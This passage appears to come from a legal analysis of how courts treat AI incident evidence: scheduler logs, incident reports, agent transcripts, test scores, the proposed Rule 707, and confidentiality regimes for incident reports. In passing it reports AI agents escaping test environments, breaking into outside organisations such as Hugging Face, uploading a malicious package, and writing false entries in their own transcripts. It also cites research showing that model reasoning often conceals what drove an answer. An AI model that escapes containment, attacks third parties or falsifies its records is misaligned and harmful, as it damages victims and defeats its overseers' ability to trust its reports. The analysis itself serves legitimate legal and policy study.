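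A certificate doesn't prove that the log is accurate. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), who chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, quotes an official note that certification "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable".

If the log has thousands of entries, Rule 1006 lets a party present the total as a summary, provided the other side can examine the entries. Adding up chip-hours is simple enough for such a summary. Converting them to FLOP requires a utilisation figure, and a party will probably need an expert to prove it.

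### Hearsay and the developer's own words

Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers to prove its contents are true. Courts generally exclude it because nobody could cross-examine the person when they made the statement.

Suppose the software company offers the incident report to prove that staff saw the alert. Rule 801(d)(2) exempts a party's own statements from the hearsay bar when its opponent offers them. The exemption covers what an employee says about matters within her job while she holds it, so the hearsay rule doesn't exclude the engineer's sentence. It generally doesn't matter whether she saw the alert herself. The developer has little basis to object that it couldn't cross-examine its own employee, and it can call her to explain what she meant.

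Now suppose the developer offers the same report to prove that a misconfigured connection caused the escape. The exemption doesn't apply, because the statement is its own and not its opponent's. The developer will usually have to rely on Rule 803(6), the exception for business records. It must show that:

- someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event;
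- the business kept the record in the course of a regular activity;
- making such records was a regular practice.

The judge has to find these conditions more likely true than not, a stricter test than the one for authentication. Even then, the judge must exclude the record if the other side shows that its source or how it was prepared makes it untrustworthy.

The leading case on accident reports is *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943). Two days after a train struck a car at a crossing in Massachusetts, the train's engineer gave a statement to a railway manager and a state official. He died before the trial, and the railway offered his statement in its defence. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude it. The railway may have taken such statements regularly, but the court held that their "primary utility is in litigating, not in railroading". If regular practice were enough, any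 company could create evidence for itself by routinely recording its own version of each accident.

Some accident reports are still admissible under *Palmer*. In *Lewis v. Baker* (1975), the federal appeals court for New York let a railway use its reports on a worker's injury. The people who wrote them had not been involved in the accident, and the railway needed the information for its monthly filings to a federal regulator.

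An AI developer has a reasonable argument for admitting its own report if its security team writes one after every outage and the author had nothing to do with the test. A legal duty to report incidents would also help. The argument is much weaker if the author ran the test or if lawyers were already preparing for a lawsuit. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in after 15 states had told it to preserve evidence, so a federal judge would probably not let OpenAI use the report to prove its own account.

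An opponent could use that report against OpenAI much more easily. California is suing in state court, where the state's Evidence Code applies. The code also admits a party's statements as evidence against that party, but it is narrower on ordinary employees, whose statements are generally admissible against the company only if it authorised them to speak for it.

The asymmetry has limits. Even if the court excludes the incident report, the developer can call the engineer to testify about the connection. If the software company reads the jury only the sentence about the alert, Rule 106 lets the developer add any other part that the jury should in fairness consider at the same time, even if that part is hearsay.

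An outside investigator's report counts as the developer's statement only if the developer authorised it or adopted its contents. OpenAI used the findings of METR and Redwood's researchers in its own report, so an opponent could argue that OpenAI adopted those findings. That argument would not cover everything else the researchers wrote.

Sometimes hearsay isn't an issue. If a state accuses a developer of misleading customers, it offers the system card to prove that the developer made a claim, not that the claim was true. The state can then bring its own evidence that the claim was false.

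Another amendment, due to take effect on 1 December 2026 unless Congress acts, would let a testifying witness's earlier inconsistent statements count as proof. At present, they generally do so only if she made them under oath, for instance at a deposition. Otherwise, jurors may use them only to decide whether to believe her. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) proposed the amendment, and Furman reports that the Supreme Court approved it. If a cloud provider's engineer testified that a connection was secure after messaging a colleague that it wasn't, the jury could then treat her message as evidence that the connection wasn't secure.

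### Records that no person wrote

Rule 801 defines a statement as something a *person* asserts. Courts have therefore often held that purely machine-generated data is not hearsay.

In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the defendant claimed that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. Prosecutors offered a Google Earth image with a marker at the coordinates of the arrest. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the marker wasn't hearsay because the program had placed it automatically, though a marker placed and labelled by hand would have been. The court treated doubts about the program's accuracy as a matter of authentication.

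The scheduler records start times and processor counts automatically, so either side can offer them without a hearsay exception. If the engineer who launched the test typed the label "isolated network" into the same log, however, that label is her assertion, and the developer needs the business-records exception to offer it as proof that the network was isolated.

In the transcripts from Anthropic's July incidents, the test instructions included the false statement that Claude had no internet access. A victim could offer that statement to show what Anthropic told the model. It wouldn't be hearsay, because the victim wouldn't be offering it to prove that Claude had no internet access.

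If a developer had a model write its incident report, a judge who took the definition of hearsay literally might find that the report contained no person's statement and was therefore not hearsay. The developer would then have avoided *Palmer* by using a model instead of an engineer to write the report. A judge could prevent this by treating the report as the developer's own statement if staff chose the model's instructions and approved the text. That seems the better view, since the developer's motive to shift blame can influence a prompt as easily as it can influence a report that staff write themselves.

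### Whose statement is an agent's reasoning?

Courts have not settled how to treat the reasoning that an AI agent writes before it acts. There are at least three possible answers.

A judge could treat the reasoning as machine output, like the marker on the map, and the hearsay rule would then not stop either side from using it. Another judge could treat it as the developer's statement because the developer built and ran the system. The hearsay rule would then not stop the software company from using it, but the developer would need an exception. A third possibility is that the system counts as the developer's legal agent, so that its words are treated like an employee's. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the law, rejects this and treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

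Whether a court treats a model's reasoning as machine output or as a statement subject to the hearsay rule matters most when the reasoning helps the developer. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude uploaded a malicious package after wrongly concluding in its reasoning that its environment was simulated. Anthropic would have good reason to show a jury that passage, because it makes the act look like an error rather than an attack. If the passage is machine output, the hearsay rule doesn't exclude it, even though nobody can cross-examine the model.

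An agent's written reasoning may not reveal why it acted. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. Newer models may differ from these two older ones, and complicated tasks may also force a model to write down more of its planning. Even so, a jury shouldn't treat written reasoning as a full account of a model's motives, the way it might treat a diary.

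A sensible judge would treat the transcript as good evidence that the agent produced certain words before it acted, and that the developer's systems stored a warning its staff could have read. Either side should bring an expert who has tested the connection before arguing that the words explain the act. For example, the expert could rerun the same model snapshot many times with the belief about a simulation removed, and see whether the agent still uploads the package.

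### Test scores and expert evidence

If the developer offers its 98% score to prove that the model was well behaved, the system card is hearsay and the score also raises technical questions. The developer would usually address these by calling an expert under Rule 702. It must show that, more likely than not, the expert's testimony will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, and results from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method and how often it goes wrong.

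The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) collected several recent rulings on experts who used AI, and they give some idea of what courts expect. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a federal judge in Delaware excluded parts of a damages calculation, partly because the expert couldn't explain how a commercial tool had scored the importance of patents. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York state court distrusted an expert who had checked his figures with Microsoft's Copilot but couldn't remember his prompt. The court tried Copilot itself and got a different value each time it entered the same prompt. By contrast, the judge in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight* admitted an engineer's opinion because he had finished his own analysis before using ChatGPT to confirm it.

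The developer's expert would have the same difficulty as Weber's if she couldn't supply the prompts, settings and model snapshot behind the 490 successes. She should give the margin of error. With 500 tasks, the model's underlying success rate could plausibly be from about 96% to 99%, if the tasks are a fair sample. She should also be ready to explain why success in a test predicts anything about a real network.

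### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on AI, but it may not apply when a party offers AI output without an expert. National Law Review's *AI Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that such output usually has to satisfy only the rules on relevance and authentication. The witness who presents it may be a technician who ran the system but doesn't know how it works.

Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The committee published a draft in August 2025 that applied Rule 702's tests to "machine-generated evidence" whenever a human witness would need to be an expert to give the same evidence. It exempted "simple scientific instruments". Furman reports that of 59 written comments received by the deadline, three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

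The committee revised the draft in May 2026. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machines, drops the exemption for simple instruments and requires notice to the other side. It would normally require an expert to explain the system, but in exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

This version of the rule would not apply to the scheduler log, because the scheduler is ordinary software that records events. It would not normally apply to a transcript's list of commands either. An AI agent produced the list, but the list records what the agent did and is not an expert conclusion. The rule would apply to the estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face if a party offered it without an expert, because a model produced the estimate by classifying transcripts. The same would be true of an AI monitor's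 verdict that a run was malicious and of many scores that depend on an AI grader.

Rule 707 may not cover an agent's account of its own motives. A person doesn't need expertise to explain why she did something, so Rule 702 wouldn't normally apply to her explanation. Rule 707 may exclude the agent's account from its scope for the same reason, although the account's reliability is far more doubtful.

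Supporters argue that the problem already exists. A federal defender told the committee that her colleagues were seeing this kind of evidence in criminal cases. She wanted the stricter test to apply to tools that analyse a copy of a phone's contents to infer relationships between people, but not to tools that only make the copy. The committee's reporter, who prepares its drafts, argues that it makes little sense to require proof of reliability from a party that calls an expert but not from one that doesn't.

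The Justice Department replies that the problem is still hypothetical and that judges already have the powers they need. Other critics objected to the wording of the first draft. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) said that "machine-generated" covered technology with no AI in it, and feared that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence. The American Association for Justice (2026), which represents trial lawyers, saw "a vast difference" between a Google Maps result and a thermometer reading, and doubted that judges would apply the exemption consistently. According to the National Law Review, some commentators also worried about the cost of experts for poorer litigants. In January 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules received testimony that judges shouldn't have to adapt a rule for human experts to models and algorithms.

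The new draft addresses the complaint about scope fairly well, but not the one about cost. An individual suing a developer might have to hire an expert before using the developer's own AI monitor as evidence. A judge could reduce that burden by making the developer hand over its validation studies.

The committee didn't send the revised draft forward in May, and its supervisor, the Standing Committee, took no action in June. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that speakers at the committee's 15 October panels in Boston struggled to separate AI output from ordinary uses of software. The rule has not been adopted. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project.

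The committee also discussed a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes. A party who challenged an exhibit would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated it, at least in part. The party offering the exhibit would then have to prove that it was more likely than not authentic. In a survey, 15 of 931 federal judges said they had encountered a deepfake challenge.

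The text of this rule covers any item, though people usually discuss it in connection with fake videos. It could therefore apply to transcripts like the 96 from the Hugging Face case that contain an agent's false entries. Today, testimony from an engineer who retrieved such a file from the right server would probably be enough to authenticate it. Under the draft, a party with specific evidence of false entries could force closer scrutiny of the file, but a vague suspicion that agents sometimes lie would not be enough.

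### When nobody can examine the machine

American courts have faced similar questions about breath-testing machines. In the late 2000s, drunk-driving defendants in several states demanded the source code of the Intoxilyzer, made by CMI. Breunig, in *Breathalyzer source code cases provide a precendent for LLM-generated evidence*, quotes a law review article that called it circular for the state to argue that the machine was reliable because it produced results and that the results were right because the machine was reliable. Breunig writes that judges began throwing out convictions because CMI refused to provide the code, and that the company eventually agreed to some audits.

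Courts didn't give the code to everyone who asked. In *State v. Underdahl* (2009), Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld an order to disclose it to one defendant, who had submitted expert material on how errors in the code could affect a result. In the same decision, it ruled against a second defendant because he had offered nothing to connect the code to his defence.

New Jersey's Supreme Court considered another machine, the Alcotest, in *State v. Chun* (2008). Experts for both sides examined its code and found flaws, including one that could affect the reported result when a driver gave a third breath sample. The court held that the machine was reliable enough to use, but imposed conditions and required corrections. When Minnesota's courts finally reviewed the Intoxilyzer's code, they too found the machine generally reliable, except for some tests it had marked as having a deficient sample.

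Examination therefore gave courts a better option than accepting or rejecting every result. A judge in an AI case could likewise order an inspection under a confidentiality order, and exclude the evidence if the developer relying on it refuses. But source code is less informative for an AI model, because much of the model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can read like a program. The proposed note to Rule 707 suggests that a party could overcome this problem by having an expert explain the model's training and show a low error rate. The opponent should then be able to run her own tests, because otherwise the court would again have to rely on the manufacturer's word.

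### England, the European Union and Ontario

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless the opposing party produces some evidence of a fault. Once there is such evidence, the party relying on the computer must prove that it worked. Until 2000, prosecutors had to prove that a computer had been operating correctly before using its records. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts returned to an older presumption about mechanical devices.

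The Post Office scandal showed how badly things can go wrong when the side relying on computer evidence also holds the records needed to challenge it. The Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, to calculate how much money each branch should have. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often accused the person running the branch of theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in Horizon cases that began between 1999 and 2015, most of them prosecuted by the Post Office. The defendants needed evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records and didn't properly disclose them.

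In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. Reform of the presumption is under way. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence and suggested separating software-generated evidence from ordinary digital material such as text messages. The American committee has struggled with a similar distinction.

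If English prosecutors charged someone based on an AI developer's logs, the defendant would face the same problem as the branch managers, because she couldn't point to a fault in records she had never seen. A better rule would require the party relying on a disputed system to first disclose the system's known faults, change history and remote-access records.

Courts in many EU countries have fewer rules about what evidence they may consider. German civil judges consider all the evidence and decide whether a fact is true according to their free conviction. They would normally read the developer's incident report and discount it for self-interest, rather than ask whether it fits a hearsay exception. The EU's own courts, which would review a Commission fine under the AI Act, also assess evidence freely. They look mainly at its reliability, including who wrote a document, for whom and in what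 circumstances. An engineer's message from the day of the alert would probably count for more than a polished account written by the legal department a month later.

Free evaluation avoids the awkward results of the American rules, but makes it harder for the parties to predict how a court will treat a record. It also depends on judges who understand the technology or appoint someone who does.

Ontario's proposals concentrate on disclosure, as a member of the drafting subcommittee describes them in Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). A party offering AI-generated evidence in a civil case may have to disclose which system produced it, how the system's maker trained it, the inputs and prompts, and evidence that the system is valid and reliable. If the party hides the use of AI and it comes to light later, the evidence would be inadmissible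 unless the party shows that its value exceeds its prejudicial effect.

Judges would not force anyone to reveal prompts, which may expose legal strategy, but could refuse evidence they can't assess without the prompts. The Toronto Lawyers' Association argued during the consultation that existing law could handle AI evidence. As of 18 November 2026, the rules still needed the Attorney General's approval and their final wording was not public, but judges had been advised to use the draft as a guide.

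Under such rules, a developer that had a model search its transcripts and report "three incidents" would have to explain how the search worked. This explanation could expose an incomplete search before the court relied on the number.

### What each exhibit needs

To get these records admitted in an American federal court, a lawyer mainly needs to match each exhibit with a witness or document that answers the likely objection.

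| Exhibit and who offers it | Likely objection | Foundation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log, either side | It has changed or omits jobs | Certificate or engineer's testimony; hashes that match an outside checkpoint; bills or power readings to test completeness |
| Compute total, either side | It excludes relevant work or uses the wrong utilisation | Access to the underlying logs; an expert to explain the conversion to FLOP |
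| Incident report, against the developer | Unfair prejudice or privilege | Proof that an employee wrote it about matters within her job |
| Incident report, for the developer | Hearsay, with *Palmer v. Hoffman* in support | Regular practice, prompt writing and an uninvolved author, or live testimony instead |
| Published test score, against the developer | It concerns another model version | The dated system card and proof of which version the case involves |
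| Test score, for the developer | Hearsay and unreliable method | An expert with the snapshot, settings, raw answers and margin of error |
| Transcript of an agent's actions, either side | The agent falsified entries | A witness who can explain the recording system; matching logs from the victim |
| Agent's written reasoning as proof of motive, either side | Nobody can cross-examine it, and it may not reflect the real cause | An expert who has tested whether the stated reasons affect the agent's behaviour |
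| AI classification of transcripts, either side | Nobody has shown that the classifier is accurate | An expert, the prompts used, and error rates on transcripts with known answers |

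## Confidentiality and limits on using incident reports against the developer

Lawmakers sometimes keep incident reports out of court, even when they would otherwise be admissible, so that people will write them honestly. Suppose an engineer at an AI company is writing a report on a break-in by the company's AI agents, and she suspects they escaped because a colleague ignored an alert. If she expects the victim's lawyers to use her report in court, she may leave out the alert, or her employer may tell her to put nothing in writing. The company and its regulator then learn less about how to prevent the next break-in. But if the law keeps her report out of court, the victim may be unable to prove that anyone ignored an alert.

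The severity of this conflict depends on what the law protects. The alert existed before the engineer wrote about it, so a law can exclude her report and still let the victim demand the alert, the agents' transcripts and the network settings, and question her colleague under oath. If the law protected those records too, the victim would have little evidence beyond its own logs.

### What American law already shields

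Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers during an internal investigation, but not the underlying facts. A victim suing the developer can therefore ask an engineer when she saw an alert, but not what she told the lawyers about it. Emailing an existing transcript to a lawyer doesn't make the transcript privileged.

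The work-product rule protects documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation. The other side can still get factual material if it has a substantial need and no reasonable alternative, but courts protect lawyers' opinions much more strongly.

Companies often hire outside investigators through a law firm to shield their reports from disclosure in lawsuits, but this can fail. In 2019, a hacker took data on about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One, which already had the security firm Mandiant on retainer. After the breach, the bank's law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same services. The bank gave the resulting report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. In May 2020, a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing, because the bank would have commissioned a similar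 one even without a lawsuit. A district judge upheld the order a month later. An AI developer would have the same difficulty protecting a root-cause analysis that a statute or its own safety framework requires.

After a data breach, the retailer Target ran an ordinary investigation and a separate one for its lawyers. In 2015 a court let it withhold most of the material from the second.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. It reports that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, restricted who could see the findings, and sometimes asked for no written report at all. The interviews can't show how common each practice is. But if lawyers respond this way when they are unsure that privilege will protect a report, the victim gets no report and the company's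 own engineers get less advice.

If a developer closes a faulty connection after a break-in, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars the victim from using the repair to prove negligence or a defect. Without the rule, a company might leave the connection open to avoid seeming to admit fault. The victim can still use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that closing the connection was feasible if the developer disputes that. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), the federal appeals court in Boston held that the rule doesn't cover an analysis of what went wrong. A jury might therefore read the part of a report that explains how the agents got out, but not the part that lists the fixes.

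California's SB 53 exempts the incident reports that developers file with a state agency from the state's public-records law, so journalists and victims can't request them there. The exemption doesn't make the reports inadmissible, so a victim who sues can still ask the developer for its copy. That is little help when the victim never noticed the intrusion, as happened at two of the organisations that Claude entered.

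### Four ways to treat a report

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American air accidents and determines their probable cause. Under a rule that dates from 1958, now in title 49 of the U.S. Code, nobody can use any part of the board's report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. But parties may use the investigators' factual reports in court, which *§ 835.2 Definitions* in the Code of Federal Regulations distinguishes from the board's report. Under the Code's *Testimony of Board Employees*, investigators may also testify about what they learned first-hand if it isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

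Lawyers have to be careful about which document a fact comes from. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which one side argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation was admissible, but the judge still struck the board's report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. The expert would have been safer working from the factual reports.

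A judge can order disclosure of unpublished parts of a cockpit recording only if a party can't get a fair trial without them, and must seal any that become evidence. Courts could treat an AI agent's written reasoning the same way when it describes a working attack.

Pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and removes names before sharing its findings with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation. The FAA promises not to use these reports for enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation another way, it still waives the penalty for someone who reported within ten days, acted inadvertently and has had no violation in the past five years.

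Makers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that may involve their products. Under 21 CFR 803.16, a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm, and the maker may deny that it did. The regulation doesn't stop a patient from offering the report as evidence, such as to show when the maker first knew of a fault. Hospitals must also report, but Congress barred anyone from using a hospital's report in a private lawsuit unless its author knew that it was false.

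The Clean Water Act offers polluters no such protection. A factory with a permit must measure what it discharges and file the results, which are public. In *Sierra Club v. Union Oil* (1987), an environmental group used a refinery's own reports to argue that the refinery had exceeded its limits. The company blamed some of the readings on sampling errors, but the federal appeals court for the western states held that a company can't contradict its own reports this way. The Supreme Court vacated the decision in 1988 because of another ruling, but the appeals court reinstated it the same year. In *United States v. Allegheny Ludlum* (2004), the appeals court for Pennsylvania disagreed and let a steel company try to prove laboratory error.

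These regimes differ mainly because outsiders would know much more in some cases than in others without the report. An airline can't hide a crash, and the board can examine the wreckage itself. The bar on using its report in lawsuits mostly keeps the board out of disputes over compensation and stops juries from deferring to it. A near miss that only the pilot noticed may stay unknown unless she reports it, so the FAA gives up its power to punish her. Device makers have to report before anyone knows the cause, and might hesitate if each report counted as an admission of fault. A discharge report contains no opinion about causes. A factory measures a pollutant by a prescribed method and has broken the law if the result exceeds the limit in its permit. Inspectors can also test the water themselves.

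### The Hugging Face break-in under each regime

Suppose OpenAI had to file a report on the July 2026 break-in with a federal agency, which then investigated. Suppose also that Hugging Face sued for damages, while California pursued its actual lawsuit for penalties and an injunction. The table shows what each side could use if Congress had copied one of the four regimes.

| Regime | OpenAI's report | Transcripts | Investigators' conclusions |
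|---|---|---|---|
| Air accidents | Both could use it, because the bar covers only the board's own report | Both could use them, with dangerous passages under seal | Hugging Face could not use them; California probably could, because it isn't seeking damages |
| Confidential aviation reports | The regulator could not use it to punish OpenAI, and outsiders would see only a version without names | Both could demand them from OpenAI | Analysts would publish general warnings, which would prove little about OpenAI |
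| Medical devices | Both could use it, but OpenAI could deny that it admitted fault | Both could use them | Both could use them if they met the ordinary rules of evidence |
| Clean Water Act | California could use it to prove each breach of a fixed limit; Hugging Face could sue to enforce the limit, but not for damages | Both could use them, but would rarely need them | Nobody would need them to prove a breach |

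The ordinary rules of evidence often allow official findings. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the hearsay exception for public records can cover an investigator's opinions as well as the facts, if they are based on a factual investigation and seem trustworthy. Without a bar like the NTSB's, a jury might well hear a federal agency's view of why OpenAI's agents escaped.

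The confidential regime is a poor fit for this break-in because it excludes accidents and crimes. It would be more useful for an escape that staff catch inside the developer's own network, where there is no victim to report it.

To copy the Clean Water Act, Congress would first need a rule whose violations can be counted, such as a ban on letting a test agent connect to an outside server. California says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times, and each of those incidents might then be a violation. But the count would come from the developer's own monitors, and outsiders could not check it the way they can test a river for pollution. Fining a developer for every escape it detected would also give it a reason to detect fewer.

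### Whether protection produces more reports

Researchers don't yet have a good test of whether these protections increase reporting by AI developers, so most of the evidence comes from other fields. Denmark changed its aviation law in 2001 to make air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protect the controllers who filed them from punishment. Naviair, which runs the country's air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Most of the increase came from kinds of event that controllers had not previously reported, while reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. The same law made reporting compulsory, so the figures can't separate the effect of immunity from the effect of penalties for not reporting.

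Companies may also behave differently from individual controllers. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel studied a programme in which the Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they reported, or if a regulator had recently taken enforcement action against them. This is probably the most relevant result for AI developers, because it concerns companies and suggests that immunity and enforcement both encourage disclosure. But the study was observational, and states that grant immunity may differ from other states in ways that also affect disclosure.

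Fear that disclosing incidents will lead to lawsuits may be exaggerated. The University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting medical errors to patients and offering compensation when they were at fault. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) found that new claims then fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits and other encounters. The study had no comparison group, so something else may have caused part of the fall. AI developers also face regulators and competitors, who are harder to satisfy than patients who want an apology and fair compensation.

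Some developers have shared incidents without legal protection. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for a May 2026 report documenting 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions. These companies cooperated voluntarily, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a less willing developer would report.

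A better study would use victims' records to estimate how many incidents developers don't report. Suppose victims detect 40 break-ins in the year before a new law, and developers report 16 of them, or 40%. If victims detect 50 the next year and developers report 30, the reporting rate has risen to 60%. A count of reports would rise even if developers were no more forthcoming and their agents were breaking into more places.

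### Proposals to protect the report

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would protect developers' reports more heavily than any of the four regimes. Developers of models that the Commerce Department considers risky would have to report incidents to the department. Nobody could use a report in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty. The same protection would also cover material that the developer created for the "sole purpose" of preparing the report. Victims couldn't obtain any of this through discovery, and the public couldn't obtain it by request.

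The U.S. Code's *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages* is a narrower precedent from railway law, barring the use of railways' own accident reports only in damages suits. Moran's bill would also stop a regulator from using a developer's report to seek a fine for the incident.

The bill lets a victim prove its case with information obtained independently of the report. Transcripts and alerts should therefore remain available, because the developer creates them for other reasons, and so should an engineering analysis that also helped staff repair the system. A cautious developer might respond by writing a frank analysis solely for the Commerce Department and giving its engineers a vaguer one.

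The hardest question is what "independently" means. The bill bars governments from using a report, or the information in it, to bring an enforcement action. Suppose the Federal Trade Commission reads in a shared report that staff ignored an alert, and then subpoenas the alert. The developer could argue that the agency would not have known to ask for it without the report. When American prosecutors force a witness to testify under immunity, they must prove that their other evidence came from an independent source. The bill doesn't specify who would have to prove this.

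Congress could avoid the dispute by stating that the protection never covers records that existed before the report, however an agency learned of them. Developers would then have less reason to be frank, but they would still have to report, because Moran's bill sets penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a violation. That seems better than letting a developer prevent a regulator from using the most damaging facts against it by reporting them.

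The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) records its referral to a House committee in June, and PolicyRisk lists one Democratic cosponsor, who joined in August.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July, would create a confidential channel for incident reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, objects that the agency receiving the reports would have no power to demand documents. The commentary recommends following aviation, where one body collects confidential reports and another investigates crashes. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes another bill that would also require incident reports, with civil penalties for violations.

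Other members of Congress want a body that can investigate. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes Senator Ed Markey's proposal for a board with subpoena power. The board would review attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure, which might exclude the attack on Hugging Face. It would also examine near misses. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports on a similar bill from two House members in November.

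Neither board would assign legal liability. This protection is weaker than the NTSB's, because a board that doesn't call staff negligent could still find that they continued a test after an alert, and a victim could show that finding to a jury. If Congress wants to keep such findings out of damages suits, it should say so expressly and require the board to publish a separate factual report.

### Proposals to limit liability itself

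Some safe harbours would protect the developer's conduct instead of its report. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in 2025, concerns AI tools for professionals such as doctors and lawyers. It would make developers immune from certain civil claims over their models' errors if they met conditions that include publishing documentation. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* describes this as limited liability in exchange for transparency.

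An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit liability for much larger harms, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the developer would have to publish safety reports and show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly.

Supporters of immunity can argue that it would persuade developers to publish much more than they do now, which would benefit the public even if nobody sued. *Liability Rules and Standards*, a report by the US agency NTIA, adds that disclosure can help defendants as well as claimants, because a careful developer can point to its procedures.

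The main objection is that an injured person would lose her claim in exchange for documents that may not have made the model any safer. A developer could publish an accurate account of a weak testing programme and still qualify for immunity. Immunity with an exception for recklessness also makes the developer's internal records more important, since recklessness depends on what staff knew. Cen and colleagues found that claimants often lose before they can obtain such records. A legislature that adopts this kind of safe harbour should at least require the developer to first disclose the relevant alerts and messages, and then prove that it met the conditions.

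Any federal bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will expire, though their sponsors can reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November and promise more investigations of AI companies. New subpoenas could give victims facts that a confidential reporting system would keep from them.

In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) discusses an alternative, compensating injured people without deciding who was at fault. Developers might pay into a fund, for example, and a company in Hugging Face's position could recover its repair costs by showing that an AI agent had broken in. It could often show this with its own logs, so keeping the developer's report confidential would harm it much less. But without findings of fault, the fund would need another way to charge careless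 developers more than careful ones, and its managers would need access to the same alerts and transcripts to do so.
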